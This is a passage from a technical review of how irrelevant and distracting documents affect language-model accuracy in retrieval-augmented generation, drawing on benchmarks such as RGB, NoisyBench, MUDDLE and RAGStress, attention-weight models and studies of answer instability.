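*Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test of this kind, called RGB. Its questions come from news that was recent at the time, so models could not easily answer from memory. Each prompt contained five documents, and the noise ratio ranged from 0 to 0.8. The first two rows of the table show accuracy in percent on the 300 English questions. The third row is a calculation for an imaginary model.

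| Distractors among the five documents | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 96.3 | 94.7 | 94.0 | 90.0 | 76.0 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 91.3 | 89.7 | 83.0 | 77.3 | 57.3 |
| Imaginary model that ignores distractors | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.6 | 94.2 | 76.0 |

Most of the loss came with the later distractors. ChatGPT's accuracy fell by 1.7 points with the first distractor and by 14 points with the fourth. But each distractor replaced a document that contained the answer, so the model's chances to find the answer dropped from up to five to only one. The imaginary model, which distractors don't affect, has a 76% chance of finding the answer in any one document that contains it, so its accuracy with *m* such documents is 1 − 0.24^*m*. Its accuracy also falls most with the later replacements. The shape of the RGB curve may therefore be due more to the missing copies of the answer than to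 distraction.

Distraction did cause some of the errors. When asked for Tesla's revenue in the first quarter of 2022, ChatGLM2-6B gave \$16.86 billion, which a distractor listed as "automotive revenue". The right answer was \$18.76 billion.

Gao and colleagues found a curve of the opposite shape, using prompts fixed at 128,000 tokens that always included the gold passage. The table shows percent accuracy on 200 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with repeated sentences as the other filler.

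| Model | No distractors | 1% distractors | 10% | 100% | Share of the total loss that came in the first 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5 | 35.0 | 29.0 | 23.0 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0 | 69.0 | 45.5 | 32.5 | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.0 | 85.5 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 58% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 91.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 77.5 | 50% |

Here, the first 10% of distractors caused between 50% and 82% of the loss. They would have caused 10% if every distractor did equal harm. Results on three other question sets mostly followed the same pattern.

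A prompt of 128,000 tokens holds about 1,000 passages, so the first 10% is about 100 distractors. Few classifiers receive that many documents. At 4,000 tokens, or about 30 passages, the first 10% is only three distractors, and the early drop is much smaller. Llama 3.1 8B scored 89.0% with no distractors, 89.5% with 10%, and 82.5% when distractors filled the rest of the prompt around the gold passage. For the other three models, the first 10% caused 24 to 32% of the loss, but each figure is based on 200 questions, so these shares are very uncertain.

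Qing, Shi and Vosoughi (2026), in *UTILMEM*, report that far fewer distractors seriously damaged answer quality. Their models wrote long answers based on a user's past conversations with an assistant. The prompt always contained all the relevant conversations, plus up to 40 others in shuffled order. Two language models graded each answer against a reference answer that a model had written from the relevant conversations alone. The reference answer scores 100.

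| Model | Distractors needed to lose a quarter of the score | Score with 10 distractors | Score with 40 distractors | Score with 10 unrelated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 1.5 | 48.2 | 47.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.7 | 59.2 | 56.0 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 2.2 | 63.1 | 57.2 | 71.3 |

Adding about two distractors lowered the score by a quarter, and going from 10 to 40 lowered it by at most 6 more points. Unrelated conversations did less harm at first, but with 40 of them, scores were around 57 to 60, close to what the two larger models scored with 40 distractors.

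The steep initial loss may be partly a product of the scoring. With no distractors, the graders scored a light paraphrase of the reference, so a score near 100 was almost guaranteed. Once the prompt contains anything extra, the model has to write a new answer, which may differ from the reference and lose points even if nothing distracted the model. A run with a little neutral filler would have measured this effect. Each distractor is also a whole conversation, and a long answer, unlike a single label, can lose quality gradually.

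### What a filter gains

If the first few distractors do most of the harm, removing only some of the distractors should help little. Gao and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They started with 131,000 tokens, 80% from distractors and 20% from random passages, and removed distractors about 20,000 tokens at a time. They also ran the reverse test, starting with 20% distractors and removing random passages.

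Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both tests as the prompts shrank to 47,000 tokens. At that length, distractors still made up 44% of the prompt in the first test. Removing distractors became clearly better only in the last step, to 27,000 tokens, which reduced their share to 3%.

Gao and colleagues conclude that filters help mainly by shortening the prompt, unless they remove almost every distractor. The mirror-image test supports this, because accuracy rose even though about 26,000 tokens of distractors stayed in the prompt throughout. Their third test, which shortened the prompt while holding the distractors' share at 20, 50 or 80%, is harder to interpret. Accuracy rose by similar amounts at all three shares, but at 20%, shortening the prompt also cut the number of distractors from about 210 to 43. The smaller number of distractors, rather than the shorter prompt, may explain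 the increase in accuracy.

A filter can also delete evidence. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that rescoring a model on a shortened prompt mixes the gain from removing irrelevant text with the loss from removing useful text. The paper's remedy is to run the same items twice, once with indiscriminate cuts and once with cuts that spare the relevant text.

### A one-head model of attention

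A simple model of attention can reproduce the early drop. A language model contains many attention heads, each with its own set of attention weights. A head computes a score *s* for every earlier part of the prompt, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of part *j* = e^(*s*ⱼ) / (sum of e^(*s*ᵢ) over all parts *i*)

Suppose the prompt contains one gold passage and *n* irrelevant passages of the same length. If every irrelevant passage has a score of *s* and the gold passage leads by *g*, with a score of *s* + *g*, then the weight on the gold passage is

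e^(*s*+*g*) / (e^(*s*+*g*) + *n*e^*s*) = e^*g* / (e^*g* + *n*)

| Lead of the gold passage (*g*) | Irrelevant passages (*n*) | Weight on the gold passage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.21 |

Ten passages that resemble the evidence (a lead of 1) take away nearly as much weight as a thousand that don't (a lead of 5). The gold passage's weight falls to one half when the number of irrelevant passages, *n*, equals e^*g*, where *g* is the lead. That is about 148 passages for a lead of 5 but fewer than 3 for a lead of 1. To keep the same weight with ten times as many irrelevant passages, the lead must grow by ln 10, or about 2.3.

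For a mixed prompt, let *m* of the *n* passages be distractors, over which the gold passage has a smaller lead, *h*. The weight becomes

1 / (1 + (*n* − *m*)e^(−*g*) + *m*e^(−*h*))

With 1,000 passages, *g* = 8 and *h* = 2.5, the gold passage has a weight of 0.75 when there are no distractors, 0.46 when there are 10, 0.11 when there are 100, and 0.01 when all the other passages are distractors. The first 10% of distractors cause 87% of the fall. Gao and colleagues derive a similar formula that counts tokens and prove that the weight always falls fastest at the start.

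These leads are realistic. Gao and colleagues measured leads in Llama 3.1 8B, looking only at retrieval heads, the 1 or 2% of heads that do most to find relevant text. The leads averaged about 7 to 10 over the repeated sentences and 2 to 3 over distractors. The average gap between the two leads was 5.83, so one distractor token took as much attention as about 340 (e^5.83) tokens of repeated sentences.

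Real irrelevant passages have different attention scores, so the more of them there are, the closer the highest of their scores is likely to come to the gold passage's score. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes the length of a prompt from its "effective distractor count". In the paper's experiment, every prompt had 300 records and about 20,000 tokens, but accuracy depended on how easily a model could confuse the other records with the right one. The experiment did not measure the effective count or the attention scores.

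### How well does the simple model match real ones?

The formula gives an attention weight but doesn't show whether the model answers correctly. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) measured how the two are related. Each prompt hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in other text, and the model had to complete the code. For each of 126,473 trials on five small models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters), Liu recorded the weight that eight attention heads gave to the evidence and the probability of the correct code.

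The logarithm of the attention weight on the evidence explained 35 to 58% of the variation in the loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the prompt's length explained only 2 to 8%. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the attention weight fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply.

A threshold like this could explain why the curve starts flat in some tests and steep in others. In the one-head model, if the lead is 5, the weight stays above 0.35 with up to 275 irrelevant passages, but if the lead is 1, it does so with only up to 5. Adding a few irrelevant passages to a short prompt might not reduce accuracy, while adding them to a long prompt already near the threshold would. The 0.35 threshold comes from one small model on one task, so it may not apply to others.

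Liu did not change the attention weights, so these results can't show that low attention causes the errors. Gao and colleagues did change them, by lowering the "temperature" of the attention formula from 1 to 0.9. This enlarges every lead by 11% and should move weight towards the gold passage, but accuracy fell at every share of distractors. They suggest that the change disrupted other computations, because the model had learned to work at a temperature of 1. They also found that the leads, which are fixed in the one-head model, change with the mix of distractors and filler. The gap between the lead over filler and the lead over distractors shrank from 8.0 with 1% distractors to 4.1 with 90%.

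The one-head model leaves out most of a real language model, including the other heads and layers and the information each head passes on. It also can't explain harm in prompts that have no gold passage to lose attention weight. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested such a prompt, "The capital of Germany is", which models could complete from memory. Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowered the model's score for "Berlin" by 1.1 (on the logarithmic scale that models use before computing probabilities), and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3.

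Kukreja and colleagues traced part of this effect to about ten attention heads, roughly 1% of the total. When the irrelevant sentence was present, these heads moved some of their attention to it and contributed less to the right answer, mostly because they passed on less information from the question. Stopping them from attending to the irrelevant text recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy on four other tasks. A safety filter may have a similar problem when harmless passages change its verdict.

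### Does length do harm by itself?

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that irrelevant text does harm even when it attracts no attention, which would mean that competition for attention is not the whole explanation. They inserted up to 30,000 tokens between the facts and the question in short problems. One of their tasks was MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. With essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems word for word, but its accuracy fell by 24.2 points.

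Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank space, and accuracy still fell on all four tasks. It also fell when they moved the facts next to the question. With 30,000 blank tokens before the facts and question, Llama's accuracy fell by up to 20 points and Mistral 7B's by up to 17, depending on the task.

Finally, they masked the filler, so that the model attended only to the facts and the question, but the positions of the two were still 30,000 tokens apart. On MMLU, Llama's accuracy fell by 21.1 points from 62.8%, and Mistral's by 11.8 points from 53.8%. The filler couldn't have caused these drops by drawing attention away from the evidence, because its attention weight was zero.

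Liu objects that masking is a poor imitation of a long prompt because it leaves a huge gap between two pieces of text, which never occurs in training. On the secret-code task with 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 96 to 99% when neutral filler was visible and 48 to 54% when the same filler was masked. With filler made of random numbers, masking lowered the score by 46 points. If length itself caused the loss, visible filler should have lowered scores at least as much. One result from Du and colleagues also fits this objection, since Llama lost 50 points on a coding task with masked filler but only 19.4 with visible blank space.

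Copying a code is easier than answering an exam question, though. Liu also tested Qwen2.5 1.5B on MMLU with 4,096 tokens of filler:

| Filler | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1 |
| Neutral text | 57.5 |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9 |
| Blank space | 36.0 |

Blank space lowered accuracy by 23 points even though it contains nothing that competes with the evidence, which is evidence against the view that only competition matters. But neutral text of the same length lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, so length alone can't explain the loss either. A long run of blanks may be as unfamiliar to the model as a masked gap. Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, so the comparison doesn't show what causes the losses that Du and colleagues found at 30,000 tokens.

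Gao and colleagues' accuracy tables also allow a comparison between prompts that differ in length but contain the same amount of distracting text. A prompt of 32,000 tokens with 80% distractors contains about 200 distracting passages, as does a prompt of 128,000 tokens with 20%. The longer prompt has 96,000 more tokens of other filler. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the two, averaged over the four question sets.

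| Model | Change with 96,000 more tokens of repeated sentences (points) | Change with 96,000 more tokens of random passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +5.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −18.6 | −23.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.6 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | −1.0 | −1.4 |

Each change has a margin of error of up to about 5 points. The extra length clearly hurt Qwen2.5 7B, even when it consisted of repeated sentences, but made almost no difference to Qwen3-Next 80B, so the harm from length depends on the model. In the tests with blank space, GPT-4o lost only 1.0 point on MMLU at 30,000 tokens and Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9. A Claude model fell 67.6 points to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its replies may have been unusable.

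The "competition" in the title of Liu's paper includes contradictions as well as irrelevant text. The competing filler consisted of sentences about the codes of 51 different things, chosen at random. A prompt of 32,000 tokens contained about 50 sentences that gave the river a different code, which are misleading rather than irrelevant. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97 to 100% without any contradictions and 25 to 52% with at least one. The number of sentences about the codes of other things explained at most 0.3% of the variation in the loss. Liu's results are therefore strong evidence that contradictions reduce accuracy, but they provide little evidence about the effect of distractors.

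### Where the evidence sits

Models generally make better use of evidence at the beginning or end of a long prompt than in the middle, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". The fact-checking models that Bernardelle and colleagues tested often showed this pattern too.

The gold passage's position should matter more in long prompts. In the one-head model, we can treat a poor position as a reduction in the gold passage's lead. Suppose that being in the middle reduces a lead of 5 to 3. With 10 irrelevant passages, the weight on the gold passage falls from 0.94 to 0.67, which may still be enough for a correct answer. With 100, it falls from 0.60 to 0.17.

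*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) found this pattern in one model, Qwen. With unrelated prose as filler, the question's position had almost no effect on any of five models at 8,000 tokens. At 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, Qwen's accuracy dropped by 29 and 30 points when the question was in a bad position.

The kind of filler made a much larger difference. When it consisted of other questions with worked solutions, accuracy at 64,000 tokens fell by 94 points for Qwen and 88 for MiMo-v2-Flash, which unrelated prose hadn't affected. When the target question was in the middle, 76% of errors matched the answer to one of the filler questions, compared with 22% when it was at the end. The models seem to have answered the wrong question, much as a text classifier can copy the label of a retrieved example.

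### Is there a formal limit on the error rate?

Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *C-RAG*, provide a formal bound that applies at inference, when a trained model is in use. The builder runs the system on *N* calibration items with known answers and measures its average risk, *R*. Risk can be any measure between 0 and 1, so for a classifier it can be the error rate. For a confidence level of 1 − δ, the upper limit on the true risk is the largest *b* for which

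*R* ln(*R*/*b*) + (1 − *R*) ln((1 − *R*)/(1 − *b*)) ≤ ln(1/δ)/*N*

A classifier that makes 120 errors on 1,000 calibration items gets a limit of 14.3% with 90% confidence. C-RAG computes a second limit from the binomial distribution, about 14.0% here, and uses the smaller of the two.

The bound assumes that calibration items and live items come from the same distribution, so it covers irrelevant documents only if the calibration prompts contain them to the same extent as the live prompts. If the corpus later fills with irrelevant documents, the bound no longer holds. Kang and colleagues also prove a version for live items that differ from the calibration items, but the builder has to know how large the difference can be. Neither version predicts how the error rate would change with the noise ratio.

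They also prove that retrieval lowers the limit on risk, under much stronger assumptions. The proof treats the language model as having a single attention layer and each retrieved example as a single token. It requires both the model and the retriever to be better than chance. In a large enough corpus, these assumptions imply that about 90% of the retrieved examples match the query's meaning. In RAGuard, only 16.4% of the posts support the correct verdict, so the theorem gives little reason to expect noisy retrieval to help.

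*Retrieval-Guided Fine-Tuning as Noisy Estimation* (Lad and Hao, 2026), whose own bounds cover retrieval during training, describes a 2025 bound by Guo and colleagues that deals directly with noisy retrieval at inference. The 2025 bound applies to linear regression, where the task is to predict a number, and assumes that the noise in the example ranked *i* grows in proportion to *i*^*q*. The number of examples worth retrieving then has a ceiling proportional to *d*^(1/(2*q*)), where *d* is the number of input variables. In that setting, the model should receive fewer search results when their quality declines faster with rank. With 10,000 variables, for example, the ceiling is proportional to 100 if *q* is 1, but to 10 if *q* is 2.

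## Are newer and stronger models more tolerant?

Stronger models tend to lose less accuracy to random documents than weaker models do, but they can lose just as much to distractors. Even when a model's average accuracy stays the same, irrelevant text can change its answers to individual questions. This evidence comes from question answering and multiple-choice tests, not from fact-checkers or safety filters, and nearly all of it covers models released before September 2026.

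### Eleven models with ordinary search results

In May 2025, Cao and colleagues found that models handled ordinary search results well. They gave 11 models 1,500 questions, along with the top 5 to 100 Wikipedia passages from two retrievers. Every model scored above 80% on all three robustness measures, which cover the presence, number and order of the documents. GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. For most models, accuracy generally rose as the number of passages increased.

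The evidence in a longer list of results can outweigh the harm from irrelevant passages, so these scores don't show that those passages had no effect.

A model can also score above 80% and still do seriously worse with documents. Mistral Large gave worse answers with documents on about 14% of the questions. If it had answered 60% of all the questions correctly without documents, that 14% would equal nearly a quarter of its correct answers. It was more accurate than o3-mini without documents, but with them it fell below both o3-mini and its own no-context baseline.

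Larger models answered more questions correctly but were not consistently more robust. Llama 3 8B, for example, scored higher on robustness than the 70B version. Cao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the larger model having more correct answers that could become wrong, so its lower score doesn't show that documents distract it more on any given question.

### Random documents and purpose-written distractors

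Lee and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in January 2026. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, adds irrelevant text to 11 existing tests. It tests models on four versions of each problem: one with nothing added, one with a random document, one with a random chat history, and one with a distractor that a language model wrote for that problem.

On the three retrieval tests, random documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 0.5 to 3 points. Distractors lowered it from 84% to 33% on MultihopRAG and from 87% to 37% on MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. On the third test, SealQA, they lowered it by only 1.6 points. Distractors had a much smaller effect on some other models on MultihopRAG, where OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell from 77% to 72% and DeepSeek R1 from 70% to 63%.

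Two of the other tests are closer to classification because they have fixed answer options. BBQ measures social bias with three options per question, and GPQA has difficult science questions with four options each. The table shows scores in percent.

| Model | BBQ: nothing added | Random document | Distractor | GPQA: nothing added | Random document | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.0 | 90.0 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
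| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0 | 92.0 | 67.4 | 79.0 | 71.3 | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 93.0 | 87.0 | 33.7 | 81.6 | 76.5 | 76.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 | 85.0 | 74.4 | 78.2 | 75.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 94.0 | 90.0 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 51.6 | 60.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 73.0 | 52.6 | 61.0 | 30.0 | 17.4 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 82.0 | 54.0 | 61.6 | 66.7 | 39.9 | 60.7 |

On BBQ, random documents lowered accuracy by 2 to 8 points for the five larger models and by 20 and 28 points for the two smallest. With distractors, the larger models generally lost more, dropping 19 to 59 points compared with 12 and 20 for the two smallest. DeepSeek R1 fell to 33.7%, about the accuracy expected from guessing among three options.

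Averaged across all 11 tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 6 points with random documents, while the two smallest models lost 12 and 14. With distractors, every model lost between 15 and 24 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost slightly more than any other.

The distractors may reduce accuracy more than anything a retriever would return. Lee and colleagues removed those that helped solve the problem, but some of the rest may support a wrong option, which would make them misleading rather than irrelevant.

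### Two errors in reading NoisyBench

On BBQ, distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 94% to 60.5% and DeepSeek R1's from 93% to 33.7%, according to the paper's table. With random documents, the two models scored 90% and 87%. The paper's discussion mistakenly cites the larger drops as evidence that random content is enough to make a model misbehave.

The headline performance drop of up to 80% is relative and comes from DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B, the weakest of the seven models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's relative drop was 38%.

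The figure is so large because Lee and colleagues average the 11 scores with a harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals:

harmonic mean = 11 / (1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂ + … + 1/*x*₁₁)

A score close to zero has a very large reciprocal, so it can sharply lower a harmonic mean. On one customer-service test, the 8B model fell from 10.2 to 0.8. That raised the score's reciprocal from 0.10 to 1.25, while the other ten reciprocals add up to only 0.49. The harmonic mean therefore fell by about 80%, from 32.4 to 6.3. If that one score had stayed at 10.2, the harmonic mean would have fallen by 43%, to 18.6. The arithmetic mean fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8, which is still a severe loss.

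### Whole documents from a real search

*MUDDLE*, published in August 2026, tests newer models on real documents. Each of its 270 questions has one source document that contains the answer. The prompt contains that document alone or with two or four others, each 10 to 40 pages long, which are either distractors or random documents. The distractors came from searches on the source's topic and were checked to confirm that they don't contain the answer. The random documents are distractors from other questions, so they have a similar length. A language model graded the answers, and the table shows the percentage it marked correct.

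| Model | Source only | 2 random documents | 2 distractors | 4 random documents | 4 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3 | 76.7 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 72.6 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

With four distractors, GPT-5 mini lost 5.6 points (*p* = 0.008) and Grok 4.3 lost 6.2 (*p* = 0.026), both statistically significant. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. Only GPT-5 mini did clearly worse with distractors than with random documents of similar length. Each condition was run only once.

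These losses are far smaller than those on NoisyBench, even though four distractors more than tripled the length of the prompt. But the baseline prompt already contained a lot of irrelevant text, because the typical source document was about 30 pages long and the answer usually took up only a small part of it. *MUDDLE* therefore measures how accuracy changes when more irrelevant text is added to a long prompt, not when the first irrelevant page is added.

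### Steady averages, changing answers

A small change in average accuracy doesn't mean that a model ignored the irrelevant text. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of exam and trivia questions. They tested eight models on four sets of questions, running each question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it (twice with each of ten texts). For each question *i*, they estimated

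Δᵢ = (chance of a right answer with the added text) − (chance without it)

The average of Δᵢ is the change in overall accuracy. Instability is their term for the average of |Δᵢ|, which ignores the sign. They also report the average drop among the 10% of questions where accuracy fell most. They correct both instability and this drop by subtracting an estimate of the noise floor, the part due to ordinary variation between runs.

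The table shows the results for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. The models did no reasoning before answering, or as little as their settings allowed.

| Model | Accuracy without added text (%) | Change in accuracy (points) | Instability | Drop in the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
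| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1's accuracy didn't change, but its instability was 4.3 points. Since accuracy stayed the same, gains and losses must each account for half of that, about 2.15 points. On 1,000 questions, GPT-4.1 would be expected to lose about 22 right answers and gain about 22 others. Instability compares the chances of being right rather than two individual labels, so it isn't a flip rate.

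The meaningless text sometimes changed the average scores. It raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's by 8.5 points on GPQA and lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's by 5.9 points on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions.

Someone who only needs a classifier's overall accuracy can mostly ignore new errors and corrections that cancel out. These changes matter more to a person whose message a safety filter blocks, or to an editor checking one claim, because corrections elsewhere don't help the person who receives a new error. On the worst-affected tenth of MMLU-Pro questions, GPT-5.4's chance of answering correctly fell by an average of 26 percentage points.

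It is also hard to predict which labels are at risk. The changes on MMLU-Pro had an average correlation of zero between models, so if the added text made one model get a question wrong, it was no more likely to make another model get it wrong. Sampling noise doesn't explain this, because each model's own changes were fairly repeatable. A builder who switches to a new model therefore can't rely on the old model's list of fragile items. Ambiguous wording didn't predict the changes. A model's uncertainty without the added text weakly predicted how much its answer would change (a correlation of 0.21), but not whether the change would be for better or worse.

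Adding even ten tokens of made-up words caused some instability on MMLU-Pro. With GPT-5.4, the questions affected by ten tokens were largely different from those affected by 10,000 (the correlation was 0.08), so a test at one prompt length doesn't identify the items at risk at another.

Random web pages also made GPT-5.4's answers unstable, so the instability isn't limited to documents as artificial as made-up words. Earlier question-and-answer exchanges caused the most instability, perhaps because they look most like the task. Zhang and colleagues didn't test distractors, which could well do more damage.

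### Does each new generation improve?

GPT-5.5 was much steadier than GPT-5.4 on three of the four sets of questions, but not on SimpleQA, where its worst-affected tenth fell by 11.0 points, compared with 7.4 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was less steady than the older GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro. Three models from one company are too few to establish a trend.

The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant can make its answers less stable. Zhang and colleagues compared Google's Gemma 4 12B before and after this training, using an easier exam, MMLU, and 1,000 tokens of added text. Accuracy without the added text rose from 58.5% to 78.5%, but the drop in the worst-affected tenth grew from 24.5 to 40.7 points. For Qwen3.5 9B, accuracy rose by only 1.3 points, and the drop grew from 13.7 to 21.3 points. Gemma's larger drop may partly reflect that it had more correct answers to lose, but this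 can explain little of Qwen's, since its accuracy barely rose.

A model's accuracy without documents also poorly predicts how well it tolerates misleading ones. *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) tested five models on 700 multiple-choice questions, using a collection that held 12 altered versions of each correct document. About 79% of the retrieved text was altered. Some altered documents stated a wrong answer, while others had smaller faults such as a mistyped number.

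| Model | Accuracy with no documents (%) | Correct documents only | Mixed collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 81.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 91.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 74.7 |

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is the newest of the five models, and its accuracy fell the least, by 4.7 points. But accuracy fell by 17.0 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 18.4 for Qwen3 32B, the two models that were the most accurate without documents.

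One condition in *RAGStress* replaces the useful content with on-topic filler, but it isn't a true test of irrelevant text because the documents must still have contained the answers. Llama 3.1 8B scored 96% with the mildest version of these documents and only 42% with no documents, and uninformative filler couldn't produce that gain. Accuracy in this condition fell by no more than 5 points on average for any model, and Yang and colleagues suggest that off-topic content is easier to discard.

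### Does longer reasoning help?

Lee and colleagues argue that longer reasoning makes models less accurate when distractors are present. They sorted test items into five groups by how closely the distractor resembled the question. As the resemblance increased, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning. Longer distractors didn't produce longer outputs, so the extra reasoning wasn't just a response to longer prompts.

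This is a correlation, not an experiment on reasoning length. A distractor that closely resembles the question could cause both the errors and the extra reasoning, and a model that stopped sooner might have done even worse.

Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning and found that some reasoning helps. On MMLU-Pro, raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low sharply reduced both its instability and the drop in its worst-affected tenth. Raising it from medium to high did not reduce that drop further. When they asked GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, the drop shrank from 19.7 to 6.4 points. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made almost none of the calculation errors that had been common without reasoning, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

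The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A distractor may offer a plausible but false idea that the model reasons about at length, whereas made-up words give it nothing plausible to reason about. Of the two reasoning models tested on RAGuard, o4-mini was much steadier than DeepSeek R1.

Irrelevant text can also shorten a model's reasoning. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b at high effort wrote an average of 2,041 tokens of reasoning without the added text and 1,631 with it, though its accuracy fell by only 0.4 points.

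### Agents that search for themselves

Lee and colleagues turned their reasoning models into agents, which work in several steps and can call tools such as a search engine or a calculator. The agents did better than the plain models when nothing was added to the problem, but worse with random documents, random chats or distractors.

Lee and colleagues suggest that an agent relies too heavily on its tools' output and carries early mistakes into later steps. Irrelevant text may also prompt it to run unnecessary searches, which bring in more irrelevant text. These explanations are plausible, but the published comparison doesn't separate them. A fact-checking agent that plans its own searches could have the same problem, since its first results influence what it searches for next.

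*TRIO* (2026) tested question answering with some of the top five passages replaced by others ranked around 1,000th. Search-R1, a system that alternates between reasoning and searching, answered 15.3% of the MuSiQue questions correctly with one passage replaced but only 1.4% with three replaced. None of the six other methods tested at both levels lost more than 2.1 points.

Missing evidence may explain some of the loss, but evidence was missing for all the methods. Such a large drop may not be typical even of Search-R1, which fell only from 19.2% to 16.0% on a second set of questions.

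### The newest models

Research on irrelevant text lags well behind the release of new models. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to check its test questions in October 2026, but tested only six older open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

Their results do show that including the correct fact in the prompt can protect such models from being misled. Each multiple-choice question came with a true statement about the wrong year, place or person, such as a state's minimum wage in 2016 when the question asked about 2015. On questions that the models could answer without any added text, this statement led them to choose the matching wrong option 29.3% of the time. When the prompt also contained the correct fact, the rate fell to 0.9%. Each prompt held only one or two short statements, so the protection could be weaker in a long list of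 search results.

Claude Opus 5.5, introduced on September 22, 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), is among the few newer models with published results. In *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?*, Hayashi and Shin (2026) tested it and GPT-5.6-terra on 180 questions that required choosing which of four replies best suited a user, based on that user's past conversations with an assistant.

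| Text in the prompt | GPT-5.6-terra: accuracy (%) | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 20.0 | 21.7 |
| Full history | 43.3 | 54.4 |
| Only the relevant excerpt | 58.9 | 70.0 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the more accurate of the two models, but both scored 15.6 points lower (28 questions) with the full history than with the relevant excerpt alone. Both were still more than twice as accurate with the full history as with no history, so the irrelevant conversations removed only part of the benefit of the evidence.

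Irrelevant content may not cause the whole loss. The full history was almost 90 times as long as the excerpt, and Hayashi and Shin didn't test neutral filler of the same length. The excerpt also shows which of the user's many preferences matters for the question, a hint that search results might not provide even if they contained nothing irrelevant. The test used a conversation history rather than retrieved documents, so the loss in a classifier could be larger or smaller.

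A large new model can also be very sensitive to irrelevant documents before its developers train it to handle them. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a November report, compares an 80-billion-parameter model's scores on factual questions when it gets no documents and when it gets documents that don't contain the answer. The documents lowered its scores by 30 to 40% in relative terms. The drop was 10% after the model was trained on examples that included irrelevant documents.

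## What happens when each retrieved document is judged separately?

When a model judges each document in its own prompt, irrelevant documents can't distract it from the relevant ones, but it may wrongly accept some of the irrelevant ones. If most retrieved documents are irrelevant, even a model that seldom makes this mistake can accept more irrelevant documents than relevant ones.

### How a small error rate adds up

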